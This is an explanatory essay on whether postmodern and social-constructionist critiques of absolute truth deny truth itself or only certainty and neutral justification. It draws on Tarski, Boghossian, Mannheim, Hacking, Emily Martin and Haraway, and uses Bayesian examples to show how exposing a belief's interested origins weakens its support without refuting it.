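# Postmodern and Social-Constructionist Critiques of Absolute Truth: Do They Deny Truth or Only Certainty?

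## What is the difference between truth, justification and certainty?

Postmodernism and social constructionism are two families of argument about where beliefs get their authority. Writers in both examine beliefs presented as absolute truth, such as a scientific theory, a religious doctrine or an account of human nature, and argue that these beliefs carry hidden assumptions and serve somebody's interests. Critics say these writers deny that anything is true. Defenders answer that they deny only that anyone can be certain, or that anyone can justify a belief from a neutral standpoint. In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), the philosopher Paul Boghossian criticizes what he calls "equal validity", the view that there are many radically different but equally valid ways of knowing the world, and that science is only one of them. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Boghossian thinks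 the issue matters a good deal outside philosophy, because schools, courts and governments rely on observation and inference and give no weight to the reading of tea leaves.

"Postmodernist" usually refers to the French philosophers Michel Foucault, Jacques Derrida and Jean-François Lyotard, with Friedrich Nietzsche as their nineteenth-century forerunner, and often to the American philosopher Richard Rorty as well. "Social constructionist" (or "constructivist") covers, among others, scholars who study science, such as David Bloor and Bruno Latour. We can infer very little from these labels about what any of these thinkers believed. Several of them reject the names that others give them, especially "relativist". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* lists Rorty and Derrida as relativists *malgré eux* (in spite of themselves), and a reviewer of Boghossian's book complains that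 it never mentions how hard Rorty worked to distance himself from the ancient doctrine that man is the measure of all things. Bloor accepts the label, but by relativism he means the rejection of absolutism.

In everyday speech people run together truth, justification and certainty, but the dispute over absolute truth depends on the differences between them. Suppose Ana puts a carton of milk in the fridge before bed, and her flatmate drinks all of it during the night. In the morning Ana believes that there is milk in the fridge. Her belief is well justified, because she put the milk there herself, but it is false. Her brother Ben believes that the milk is gone, only because he woke up gloomy and expects the worst every morning. His belief is true but unjustified. Ben is also certain, or at least feels certain, whereas Ana would say only that she thinks there is milk and could go and look.

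### Truth

Ben's belief is true because the milk is gone. The logician Alfred Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, turned that platitude into an exact condition. His example was the sentence "snow is white", which is true if, and only if, snow is white. The quotation marks matter. On the left-hand side stands the name of a sentence, and on the right the sentence itself, in use, about snow. The general form is the equivalence schema:

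"p" is true if, and only if, p.

Tarski used the schema to test definitions of truth, not as a definition itself. A definition is adequate if every equivalence of this form follows from it. He applied "true" to sentences of a particular language, since the same string of words can be true in one language and false or meaningless in another. This relativity is harmless because it concerns only which claim the words make.

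Tarski's schema implies nothing about when anyone is entitled to assert that snow is white, and he thought that naive realists, idealists and empiricists could all accept it and go on disagreeing as before. It also provides no general procedure for finding out which sentences are true, and Tarski agreed with those who expected that nobody would ever find one. Ordinary speakers seem comfortable with this minimal account. Tarski mentions a survey in which only 15% agreed that "true" meant "agreeing with reality" to them, while 90% agreed that "it is snowing" is true if, and only if, it is snowing.

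Theories of truth disagree about whether anything further explains why the schema's instances hold. Correspondence theorists explain it by saying that truth is a relation between what someone says or thinks and some portion of reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* quotes Bertrand Russell's 1912 formula that "a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact". Deflationists think that there is nothing further to explain. It is true that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela because of political history, and it is true that the earth goes round the sun because of the physics of the solar system. These explanations have nothing in common, so on the deflationist view, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), truth has no underlying nature for a theory to uncover. Deflationists keep the word because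 it lets a person endorse everything Smith says without repeating it all.

A postmodernist who attacks the idea that truth is correspondence to reality does not thereby deny that anything is true. Deflationists reject that idea as a theory of truth but agree that "snow is white" is true. Nor does accepting correspondence make someone a realist about the world. A person can hold that truth is correspondence with facts and that the facts depend on minds. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the idealist J. M. E. McTaggart as an example.

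### Justification, knowledge and certainty

Justification is, roughly, whatever makes a belief better supported, counting only support that favours the belief's being true. The comfort a belief brings does not justify it in this sense. Some philosophers locate the support in the believer's evidence, others in the reliability of the way the believer formed the belief. Ana's belief is well supported on either account.

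Knowledge requires at least both truth and good support. Ana did not know there was milk, because there was none, and Ben did not know it was gone, because he had no evidence. Philosophers dispute what else knowledge requires, especially whether it requires certainty, but most now distinguish knowledge from certainty. One reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008), is that sceptical arguments seem to show that we are rarely or never certain, but not that our beliefs are worthless.

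"Certain" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Psychological certainty is complete conviction, which doesn't guarantee that a belief is true or justified. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* points out, John can be certain in this sense that it is raining in Paris when it is dry there and he has no reason to think it is raining. Epistemic certainty depends on how good someone's grounds for a belief are. By the rough definition in Klein's (1998) *Certainty*, a proposition is certain for people when they are fully warranted in believing it and have no legitimate grounds whatsoever for doubt. Ben had psychological certainty. It is an open question whether anyone ever has epistemic certainty about much.

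Fallibilism is the claim that any belief, however well supported, could turn out to be wrong, so none deserves complete certainty. The term comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* reports that almost all contemporary epistemologists are fallibilists, and that most of them are not sceptics. Fallibilism concerns how well our beliefs and scientific theories are supported, and does not imply that they are false. For example, 2 + 2 = 4 could not have been false, yet someone may believe it only because a teacher who was poor at most other mathematics made the class repeat it. Learning by rote from such a teacher can produce false beliefs as easily as true ones.

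Confidence also comes in degrees, which philosophers measure on a scale from 0 to 1. One way to find a person's number is through betting. Someone who thinks 80 cents a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if Berlin is the capital of Germany believes it to degree 0.8. Bayes' rule tells such a person how to respond to new evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability P becomes P/(1 − P), so that 0.9 becomes 9 to 1:

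posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds of a hypothesis before considering the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The rationality writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, on Read the Sequences. Someone rolls a die out of sight. A bell has a 20% chance of ringing if the die shows a 1, and a 10% chance otherwise. The odds of a 1 start at 1 to 5. The bell rings. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds double to 2 to 5, a probability of 2/7 or about 29%.

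Suppose someone holds a belief with probability 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, and then learns something a thousand times likelier if the belief is false. The odds fall to 99 to 1,000 and the probability to about 9%. If the person had started at 0.99999, the probability would have fallen only to about 99%. At probability 1, the odds are infinite (1 to 0), and no finite ratio reduces them. The updating formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the same result without infinities. The new probability of a hypothesis H, after learning evidence E, is the old probability of "H and E" divided by the old probability of E. Someone who gives H probability 1 gives probability 0 to the cases where H is false, so "H and E" has the same probability as E, and the result is 1 again. If E contradicts H, then E had probability 0, so the formula would require dividing by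 zero and gives no new probability.

People don't have to follow this arithmetic, and they sometimes give up beliefs they were sure of. Some philosophers object to the updating rule because it makes full certainty permanent. Others say that no one should assign probability 1 to a claim that logic leaves open, but this has awkward consequences. Someone who spreads belief evenly over every possible bias of a coin gives probability 0 to its being exactly fair, and therefore 1 to its being biased, yet seems to make no mistake. Standard Bayesian theory still assigns 1 to the truths of logic, while Yudkowsky would remove 0 and 1 from the scale altogether.

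### What "absolute" can mean

In the course of that argument Yudkowsky remarks that, once probabilities become odds, "absolute truth" no longer looks so easy to reach. The phrase there stands for probability 1, which is a degree of confidence. Whether the milk was in the fridge had nothing to do with whether Ana was sure of it. The slide from truth to certainty is common, and the word "absolute" encourages it, because people use it in at least five senses:

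- True without qualification. "It is raining" needs a place and a time before it is true or false. "It was raining in Paris at noon on 1 May 2020" needs no such addition.
- Independent of any framework, where a framework is the set of concepts, standards of evidence and background beliefs that a person or community judges by. A claim that is true in this sense stays true whoever assesses it.
- Known with certainty.
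- Never to be revised, whatever comes to light.
- Expressible in one final vocabulary, a single set of concepts fit to state the whole truth about the world.

When philosophers contrast absolutism with relativism, they usually take absolute truth to be truth that does not depend on any framework. A geologist who dates a rock to three billion years will typically insist that its age is independent in this way, since it does not depend on what geologists believe. The geologist will typically also, without contradiction, claim no certainty for the figure and drop it if a better method gives a different one.

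The differences between the other senses are less obvious. Contextualists hold that the truth of a sentence such as "Keith knows that the bank is open" depends on how demanding the speaker's standards are, so it needs qualification, but that once those standards are set, the sentence is true or false for everybody. John MacFarlane, a relativist, goes further and holds that the truth of a single use of the sentence varies with the standards of whoever is assessing it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism*, MacFarlane thinks that only the second view breaks with absolute truth in a philosophically interesting way.

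Being certain of a belief is also different from holding it permanently. A person can be certain today of something that tomorrow's evidence will rightly overturn. A person can also be unable to give up a belief without being certain of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mother who cannot stop believing that her son did not commit a murder, yet is tortured by doubt.

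Bernard Williams argued that some concepts are available only to people who live a particular form of life, so outsiders cannot state the truths that require those concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as a weak relativism. It is weak because such truths are only inaccessible to outsiders, and do not become false from their perspective. Someone who agrees with Williams can therefore give up on a final vocabulary, a single one for everything, and still hold that whatever people say truly in any vocabulary is simply true.

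### Five claims about truth and belief

Some critiques of absolute truth are more radical than others, depending on which of these senses they attack. The table lists five claims, from strongest to weakest, that cover the positions critics and defenders attribute to the writers in question. Its last column applies each claim to Ana's kitchen.

| Claim | What its holders assert | What they would say about the fridge |
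|---|---|---|
| Truth denial | No statement is true. | "There is milk" is not true, and neither is "there is no milk". |
| Truth relativism | Statements are true only relative to a framework, such as a culture or a conceptual scheme. | "There is no milk" is true in our framework and may be false in another. |
| Fact constructionism | Social activity produces the facts themselves, and not only our beliefs about them. | Without our practice of describing the world in such terms, there would be no fact about the milk. |
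| Justification relativism | Evidence supports a belief only relative to a set of standards, none of which is correct independently of all frameworks. | Perhaps the milk is simply gone, but looking inside is good evidence only by standards like ours. |
| Fallibilism | Any belief, however well supported, could turn out to be wrong, so none deserves complete certainty. | The milk is gone, and looking is good evidence, but eyes make mistakes. |

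The claims are ordered by how much of common sense each one rejects, but a claim need not imply the next. A fact constructionist can hold that a fact, once made, is a fact for everyone, as facts about money are. A justification relativist can believe in framework-independent truth and give up only on a neutral way to find it.

Denying that anything is true is the strongest position, and it has an immediate problem: it requires denying both that snow is white and that snow is not white. By the equivalence schema, anyone who denies that "snow is white" is true must deny that snow is white, and anyone who denies that "snow is not white" is true must deny that snow is not white.

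Truth relativism can be global, applying to every subject, or local, applying only to some area such as ethics or taste. A local relativist about morality might say that "it is wrong to sell people as slaves" is true relative to the moral code of the United Nations and false relative to that of ancient Greece, without holding that truths in chemistry are relative. Local relativism avoids the charge that relativism refutes itself, because the thesis itself falls outside the area it treats as relative.

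Fact constructionism is controversial because it holds that people create all facts, including those about mountains and electrons. Nobody disputes that people create the facts about money, priests and presidents. Boghossian distinguishes fact constructionism from the much less controversial thesis that our needs and interests influence which descriptions of the world we adopt. He accuses Rorty of sliding from that thesis to fact constructionism.

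Boghossian's formulation of justification relativism, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has three parts. First, it holds that there are no absolute facts about what a piece of information justifies. Second, when someone says that evidence justifies a belief, we should therefore take them to mean that it does so according to the system of standards they accept. Third, there are many such systems, and nothing makes one more correct than another. Crispin Wright objects to the second part. He argues that a relativist may want to say that the unqualified claim is itself true, though only relatively, whereas Boghossian's rewriting turns it into a claim about a system, which could be true absolutely.

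*Fear of Knowledge* divides the field differently, into three kinds of constructivism, each of which contradicts one part of what Boghossian calls the classical picture of knowledge. On that picture, the world is largely independent of us, what justifies what does not depend on society, and exposure to the evidence can by itself explain why we believe something. Constructivism about facts is the fact constructionism of the table. Boghossian argues that it works only if it becomes a global relativism about facts, which brings it close to truth relativism, though the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that relativism about facts and relativism about truth are not obviously the same doctrine. Constructivism about justification corresponds to justification relativism. Truth denial is not among the three. Fallibilism is also excluded, because it is compatible with the whole classical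 picture, since standards of justification can be objective without guaranteeing truth.

The remaining kind, constructivism about rational explanation, matches none of the five claims. It is the thesis that evidence alone never explains why people believe what they do, and that any explanation must also mention their needs and interests. Boghossian suggests that this thesis too, if true, would make equal validity plausible. But it appears to concern the causes of belief, so someone could accept it and still think that many of the resulting beliefs are true.

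## How are belief systems said to hide assumptions and interests?

Interests can shape a belief even when nobody has the facts wrong. Scott Alexander's blog post *Postmodernism For Rationalists (my attempt)* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) gives the example of the Dark Ages. He later marked the post as retracted because people he trusted told him it wasn't a good explanation of postmodernism, but the example is still useful. According to Alexander, most people on both sides of the debate over the Dark Ages agree that with the fall of Rome, Western Europe lost wealth, population and the capacity for large-scale building, and produced less literature and philosophy of lasting value. They also agree that many of these trends began before the fall, that the collapse did not reach the Islamic world, and that the Church mostly did not persecute scientists.

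None of this settles whether there was a Dark Age. Historians could define a Dark Age as any century in which the economy shrank by more than 10%, but they could as easily choose 5%. Many people also have reasons to prefer one answer. An atheist may like the story of a religion crushing progress, and a classicist may like how good Rome looks if society collapsed without it. A Catholic may not want to hear that the age the Church dominated was dark. Alexander describes postmodernism as the belief that thinking about these agendas is at least as important as thinking about the facts.

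### The argument step by step

Spelled out in full, the argument behind this kind of suspicion runs as follows:

1. People present a belief as natural or neutral, a plain description of how things are.
2. The categories in the belief rest on choices that could have gone otherwise.
3. Those choices favour some group.
4. Because the belief looks neutral, people do not question the choices.
5. So we should distrust the claim that the belief is absolutely true.

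A critic can fairly easily show that people present a belief as neutral, by quoting textbooks, laws and speeches. To show that the belief's categories could have been different, the critic needs a real alternative, such as another society that sorted the same things differently, or another description that fits the known facts equally well. A history of the categories isn't enough, because arithmetic has a history too, and that doesn't make 2 + 2 = 5 an option.

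To show that a choice favours some group, the critic has to compare it with an alternative and ask who would gain or lose by the change. Even then, a group can gain from a belief without having influenced it, as umbrella sellers do when a forecast leads people to expect rain. The claim that looking neutral keeps a belief from being questioned is even harder to support, because it is about cause and effect. Good evidence would be that hardly anyone raised doubts for years, but many people did once somebody pointed out the choice. A critic can easily skip this work and infer from the rest of the argument that looking neutral protected the belief.

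If every step holds, we have a reason to doubt that the belief is independent of any framework, but not yet a reason to think it false. Whether a belief's origins can ever count against its truth is a separate question. For example, an atheist historian's motives don't affect how many people lived in Gaul. The critic also has to assert several things as true, such as that a textbook contains certain words or that one group gained more than another, so someone who thought no statement was true could not make this argument.

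Alexander worries that the argument is too easy to use, because anyone who dislikes a fact can dismiss it as the product of a hostile power structure. He thinks people on both the left and the right have been doing this for decades. He answers that every claim may be partly subjective, but some are much more subjective than others.

### Marx and Mannheim on ideology

The argument draws heavily on the theory of ideology that Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels developed in the 1840s. In the preface to *The German Ideology*, they complain that people have always formed false conceptions of what they are and what they ought to be. They argue that the ruling ideas of every epoch are those of its ruling class, because the class that owns the means of material production, such as land and factories, also controls the means of producing ideas. People who lack those means are therefore mostly subject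 to the ruling class's ideas.

In a passage that Stanfield (2013) reprints, Marx and Engels add that every new class that wants to rule must present its own interest as the common interest, and its ideas as the only rational and universally valid ones. For example, merchants who want to abolish the privileges of the nobility will get further by demanding freedom for everyone than by demanding better terms for merchants. The merchants need not be lying, since Marx and Engels thought that the ruling class mostly believes its own account of history.

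These passages contain two different charges, that certain ideas are false and that they serve a class. McCarney (1980), in *The Real World of Ideology*, emphasizes the second. On McCarney's reading, *The German Ideology* treats thinkers throughout as spokesmen for classes, and their ideas affect the balance of forces between those classes. True ideas can also have this effect. For example, if noble privileges really were making the country poor, the merchants would gain by pointing it out.

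Marxists used the theory against their opponents. The Hungarian-born sociologist Karl Mannheim, in *Ideology and Utopia* (1929), observed that their opponents could also use it against Marxism. He also distinguished two meanings of "ideology". One, which he called the particular conception, applies to some of an opponent's statements and explains them by the opponent's interests. For example, a landlord tells a tenant that there is no money for repairs, and the tenant suspects that this is an excuse. They still agree that a look at the accounts would settle the matter.

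On the total conception, the tenant questions the landlord's whole way of thinking, including concepts such as rent and property, and explains it by the landlord's place in society. Checking the accounts no longer settles the dispute, because an accountant drew them up using those same concepts. As Horkheimer (1930) summarizes the idea in *A New Concept of Ideology*, each group has its own body of knowledge, whose parts fit together and are rooted in the group's social situation. Mannheim thought that analysts take the decisive step only when they also analyze their own thinking this way. The thought of every party in every period then turns out to be ideological.

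Mannheim denied that this was relativism and called his position "relationism". He thought that relativists start from a correct observation, that thinking about history depends on the thinker's position in life, but combine it with an old theory that all real knowledge resembles 2 × 2 = 4. Since historical knowledge does not, they conclude that it is merely relative. Mannheim gave up the old theory instead. He wrote that not even a god could state historical truths in that form, because they make sense only in terms of problems and concepts that arise in history. What we learn from our own position is, in his words, "knowledge none the less", and we still have to work out which parts of it are true and which are false.

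*Ideology, Epistemology and Work* (Vulpe, 1993) quotes the Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács's remark that Mannheim's relationism differs from relativism about as much as a yellow devil differs from a green one. Lukács also asked why Mannheim did not apply relationism to itself, and why he thought "floating" intellectuals could escape the limits of a social position when nobody else could.

I would not dismiss the distinction so quickly, but it is unstable. Suppose the concept of a Dark Age would occur only to people in certain social positions. Once they have specified what they mean by it, "there was a Dark Age" can still be true or false for everybody. This would be a weak relativism like the one the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds in Bernard Williams, and it fits Mannheim's insistence on separating true from false. But Mannheim also writes that in some areas of thought we cannot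 conceive of absolute truth independent of the subject's values and position. That sounds like truth relativism about history. It also makes it hard to see whose standards we should use to separate true from false.

Mannheim thought that people who claimed to have found an absolute usually considered themselves superior to everyone else, and that the absolute had become a tool for those who profit from distorting the present. This is a reason to examine their claims carefully, though one of those claims might still be true.

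### What "socially constructed" means

Foucault's histories and Lyotard's attack on grand narratives raise similar suspicions about claims to universal truth. Critics now often express this suspicion by calling something "socially constructed". In *The Social Construction of What?*, the philosopher Ian Hacking (1999) collected book titles that use the idea from a library catalogue, ranging from the construction of authorship to that of Zulu nationalism. He advised readers to start by asking what the point of using the phrase was, rather than by defining it. He found that people who call X socially constructed tend to hold that X need not have existed, or could have been quite different. Very often they add that X is bad as it is, and that we would be much better off if it were abolished or radically changed.

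Another precondition is that people currently take X for granted. Nobody writes books about the social construction of the Federal Reserve, because everybody knows that people set it up. A book about the social construction of the economy would have a point. Hacking notes that forty years before he wrote, newspapers hardly ever mentioned "the economy" on their front pages, but by his time people heard daily that it was up or down and reacted with fear or elation.

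Hacking sorts constructionists into six grades by how far they go, and the idea of the economy can illustrate all six. A historical constructionist describes how the idea arose and may have no view on whether it is a good one. An ironic constructionist adds that we cannot now think without it, although it could have been otherwise. A reformist thinks the idea does harm and tries to improve it. An unmasker exposes the interests it serves, hoping it will lose its authority. A rebellious constructionist maintains that we would be better off without the idea, and a revolutionary tries to change the world accordingly.

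Hacking takes the term "unmasking" from an essay by Mannheim. An unmasker tries to undermine an idea by showing what function it serves, rather than by refuting it. Naomi Scheman similarly argues that the category of gender serves ends that benefit only some members of society, and that people who use the category may be unaware of those ends. Unmasking is the part of Hacking's scheme closest to the argument from hidden interests. A historical constructionist needs to show only that things could have gone otherwise, while an unmasker also needs evidence about who benefits.

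When people call something constructed, they often mean the idea and not the object it applies to. Hacking discusses Helene Moussa's book on the social construction of women refugees in Canada. Moussa argues that legislators, lawyers, social workers and the women themselves produced the classification "woman refugee". Her claim is about the classification because everyone already knows that wars and governments produce refugees. A woman who falls outside the classification may face deportation, and those who want to stay learn to present themselves in its terms. But none of this makes it untrue that a particular woman fled her country.

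Hacking treats "truth", "fact" and "reality" separately, calling them elevator words because they raise the level of discussion. People use them to comment on the world, or on what we say about it, rather than to pick out things in it, such as rent or rocks. Saying that truth is constructed is therefore a different kind of claim from saying that gender is. Hacking knew of no one who consistently defended the view that everything, including the planet Mars, is socially constructed. Even Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann, in *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), meant that social processes produce our sense and experience of reality. So a writer who says "X is socially constructed" is not necessarily a fact constructionist.

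### The egg and the sperm

The anthropologist Emily Martin applied this kind of criticism to biology in *The Egg and the Sperm* (1991). She read the main textbooks that premedical and medical students were using at Johns Hopkins University, where she taught. In these books, the egg "drifts" or "is swept" along the fallopian tube, while sperm have strong tails, burrow through the egg's coat and penetrate it. One textbook called it amazing that a man may make several hundred million sperm a day. A section heading in another called the production of eggs "wasteful". A female embryo has about seven million egg germ cells, of which only 400 or 500 ever leave the ovaries as eggs.

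Martin wondered why nobody called sperm production wasteful. A man who makes 100 million sperm a day for sixty years makes more than two trillion. If he has two or three children, he wastes, by her reckoning, over a trillion sperm for each baby, while a woman wastes only about two hundred eggs. The comparison is not quite fair, because Martin counts only the eggs that ripen, while the textbook authors were counting all the germ cells that die earlier. But her point holds even if we count all seven million of a woman's germ cells, since there are still about 300,000 sperm for each one.

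Some of the textbook picture was also factually wrong, as biophysicists at Johns Hopkins discovered while trying to develop a contraceptive that acts on sperm. Biologists had thought that a sperm gets through the zona, the coat around the egg, by thrashing its tail, with help from enzymes that dissolve the coat. The researchers found that the sperm's forward thrust is too weak to break even one chemical bond. The tail moves the head sideways with ten times as much force, so a sperm is much better at prising itself off a surface than at drilling into one. It gets through because adhesive molecules on the sperm and the egg hold the two together while the sperm's enzymes soften the coat.

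The researchers' language took longer to change. For more than three years they still wrote that sperm attack and penetrate the egg, though only weakly. Then they began to write that the zona "captures and tethers" sperm. Another biologist, Paul Wassarman, identified a molecule on the mouse egg's coat that sperm bind to, and named it a "sperm receptor". Biologists usually call the protein with the pocket the receptor, and Martin points out that in this case that protein was on the sperm.

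Martin's evidence supports some steps of the argument better than others. Her quotations show that textbook authors presented a loaded picture as plain description. Her rewordings show that they had alternatives, since Wassarman could have followed the usual convention and put the receptor on the sperm. Her evidence is weaker on whom the picture favours. She argues that it keeps old stereotypes of weak women and heroic men alive and makes them look natural. That is plausible, but she does not measure the effect and writes that further research would show exactly what it is.

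A footnote contains the best evidence that the picture kept people from asking questions. The Johns Hopkins experiments required only glass pipettes, a pressure gauge and a simple microscope, which had all been available for more than a hundred years, so a lack of equipment does not explain why nobody had measured the thrust before. Perhaps biologists assumed that sperm were strong, but perhaps they had no use for the number until somebody wanted a new contraceptive.

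We also can't treat the lab as an independent test of whether thinking about metaphors improves science, because Martin's husband, Richard Cone, ran it and had occasionally talked to its members about her earlier work. Martin discloses this, and thinks that any awareness they had of the role of metaphor in their own research was fairly vague.

At one point Martin puts the "facts" of biology in quotation marks and argues that, in this case, they are constructed in cultural terms. Taken literally, that would be fact constructionism about fertilization. But her argument depends on the laboratory's findings. If the claim that sperm push weakly were no better supported than the old account, it could not show that the old account was wrong. She calls it "more accurate" to describe both egg and sperm as initiating action, and she expects that attention to metaphor will help us understand nature.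 Her evidence supports the conclusion that scientists chose slanted descriptions, and that some of these contained a factual error.

Measurement corrected the error about thrust but did not remove the slant. The new findings even encouraged a new stereotype, in which the egg resembles a spider waiting for its victim. Martin thought the deeper mistake was to give cells personalities at all.

### Knowledge from somewhere

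*Situated Knowledges* (Haraway, 1988) describes the difficulty of criticizing science as a product of its culture while still relying on it. Donna Haraway, a historian of science, recalls that she and other feminists wanted a strong tool for taking apart the claims of hostile science. They found it in the argument that every scientific claim is a move in a struggle for power. But the argument worked just as well against claims that feminists wanted to defend. Haraway writes sarcastically that if scientific theories were only texts, the boys could have them back, and she notes that the argument also provided an excuse for not learning modern physics.

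Haraway wanted to hold that all knowledge has a history that could have been different, and also to keep "a no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real' world". She therefore rejected two positions that most people regard as opposites. One is the claim to see everything from nowhere, as though the observer had no body, instruments or stake in the result. The other is relativism, which she describes as a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally. She calls both "god tricks" because they let people avoid saying where they are looking from and answering for what they claim to see.

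Haraway uses "situated knowledge" to mean knowledge that somebody has from a particular place, with particular equipment. She mentions the color pictures of the outer planets that *National Geographic* printed as if readers were seeing the planets directly. Engineers had assembled the pictures from digital signals sent across space and enhanced the colors. Such a picture is not neutral, but it still shows a planet and can do so more or less faithfully.

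If all views are partial, we need some way of choosing between them. Haraway prefers the views of people with little power, because she thinks these people are the least likely to forget that knowledge involves interpretation and the most likely to see through a god trick. A hotel cleaner, for example, may know more than the manager about how long it takes to clean a room. But Haraway warns against romanticizing such views. She says they are not "innocent" and need as much criticism as any others, and that belonging to an oppressed group is not enough to make someone see well.

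This is hard to read as a denial of truth or a claim of equal validity. Haraway wants "better accounts of the world" and opposes the idea that every account is as good as the next. Her position on justification is less clear. She writes that politics and ethics underlie disputes over what may count as rational knowledge, which suggests that she did not expect neutral standards for settling them. That would fit justification relativism, though she never puts it in those terms.

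The philosopher Sandra Harding, whose call for a "successor science" Haraway discusses, later argued for "strong objectivity". Harding thought that scientists who merely try to keep their values out of their work are not objective enough, because they overlook the assumptions that everyone in their community shares. She wanted researchers to examine their own assumptions and social position as critically as they examine their evidence, and to start from the lives of people whom the community usually leaves out. By this standard, the textbooks Martin studied were not objective enough.

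Harding also held that movements for social revolution have done the most to improve science. Haraway wished Harding had spent more time remembering that revolutions, social or scientific, have not always set people free.

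## Does exposing a belief's origins show that it is false?

An unmasker can be right about where a belief came from without showing whether it is true. Scientists in Nazi Germany were among the first to find that smoking causes cancer. Hitler loathed smoking and gave his own money to an institute that studied its dangers. When other countries later considered smoking bans, the tobacco industry brought up this history. The history was accurate, but it had no bearing on whether cigarettes cause cancer.

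The genetic fallacy is the mistake of inferring that a belief is false, or true, merely from how people came to hold it. Amia Srinivasan's *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019) traces the term to a 1934 book by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. At about the same time, Hans Reichenbach distinguished the "context of discovery", where a theory came from, from the "context of justification", whether it is well supported. Reichenbach seems to have had a personal reason for insisting on the distinction. The Nazis were condemning theories of "Jewish origin", including his own, and he wrote his book in Istanbul in 1933 after losing his post in Berlin. Srinivasan notes that if Reichenbach was right, his motives are philosophically irrelevant.

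Kevin Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains why a belief's origins don't show that it is false. Whether the cat is on the mat depends on the cat and the mat. Someone may believe it is there because of eyesight, an overactive imagination or a blow to the head, and the belief can be true whichever of these produced it. Similarly, Ben believed the milk was gone because of his gloomy temperament, and he was right.

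But nobody should rely on a tip after learning that it came from a magic eight ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random. Klement points out that an eight ball is right half the time, so learning where the tip came from is no evidence that it is false, though it does show that the tip was never evidence at all.

### Losing support without being refuted

Epistemologists call it "defeat" when new information takes away a person's justification for a belief. Following John Pollock, they distinguish two ways this can happen, and Christoph Kelp illustrates both in *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat*. A fan who has tickets and has checked the date several times believes that a show is on tonight. Then a message arrives saying that a band member is ill and the show is off. The message is a *rebutting* defeater because it gives the fan a reason to think that the belief is false.

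In the other case, someone looks at a surface that appears red, and then hears that a red light is shining on it. The surface would look red in that light even if it were white. This information is an *undercutting* defeater. It shows that the person can't tell whether the surface is red by looking at it in that light, but it gives no reason to think that the surface is some other color, since red things also look red under red light.

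Exposing the interests behind a belief normally provides an undercutting defeater, which attacks the connection between the belief and its support. A critic who treats the belief as refuted has mistaken this for a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the belief is false. Defeaters can also be misleading. Someone who says an object looks red only because of red lighting may be lying, and a story about hidden interests may likewise be false, so it needs evidence of its own.

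### The interested source, in numbers

Suppose a reader gives a 50% probability to the claim that a new painkiller works better than aspirin. A researcher with no stake in the claim then endorses it. This researcher endorses such claims 95% of the time if they are true and 10% of the time if they are false. The likelihood ratio is 95/10, or 9.5, so by Bayes' rule the reader's odds rise from 1:1 to 9.5:1, a probability of about 90%.

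The reader then learns that the manufacturer pays the researcher, who would have endorsed the drug 90% of the time even if it were no better than aspirin. The reader now has to redo the calculation from the start with a likelihood ratio of only 95/90, or about 1.06, which gives a probability of about 51%.

The discovery has removed nearly all the support that the endorsement gave, so the reader is almost back at the starting point. Falling to 5% would be a mistake, because the researcher's interest is not evidence that the drug fails. A more sceptical reader who began at 20% rather than 50% would have risen to about 70% on the endorsement and should now return to about 21%.

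How much support disappears depends on how strongly the interest affects what the source says:

| Source | Endorses the claim if true | Endorses it if false | A reader who began at 50% should be at |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interest | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| Mild interest | 95% | 30% | 76% |
| Strong interest | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Tends to endorse falsehoods | 45% | 90% | 33% |

An unmasker who shows only that the researcher had a stake in the result has not shown which row applies. Many researchers take money from companies and still report when a drug fails. How often the source endorses claims of this kind when they are false is the important number, and critics of ideology seldom try to estimate it.

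The origin of a claim counts against its truth only in the bottom row. Klement calls such sources "anti-reliable" and thinks they are rare, though he mentions teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe. To lower a reader's confidence in a claim from 50% to 5%, a source would have to be nineteen times as likely to endorse the claim if it were false as if it were true. Ordinary self-interest doesn't usually have that effect, because a manufacturer, for example, wants people to believe that its drug works whether or not it does.

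The calculation also assumes that the reader has no other evidence. If two disinterested researchers had independently endorsed the painkiller, the reader would have been about 99% confident, and discrediting one endorsement would lower that only to about 91%. In a simpler example from Srinivasan's *The Archimedean Urge* (2015), Mary, who tells the truth exactly half the time, says that Liz is in Hawaii. On Mary's word alone, the probability that Liz is there is 50%, but anyone who has just seen Liz in Oxford has better evidence and should use it.

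Unmasking a belief weakens the case for it most when the belief has little support apart from being widely held. According to Klement, people sometimes argue that a moral conviction is widespread because it is true and people have somehow detected this, and that no other explanation is as good. A critic can answer that upbringing or class explains the conviction at least as well. This answer commits no fallacy, since the original argument was also about where the conviction came from. If the critic is right, that argument fails, but the conviction could still be true.

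### When does a genealogy undermine a belief?

In philosophy, a genealogy is an account of how a belief or concept arose that is meant to change our attitude to it. Srinivasan quotes an early one by the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who said that if horses and cattle could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses and cattle. He implied that the Greeks gave their gods human bodies only because they were human themselves. People would have pictured human gods whatever the gods were like, which seems to undermine the belief, but the gods might still look human.

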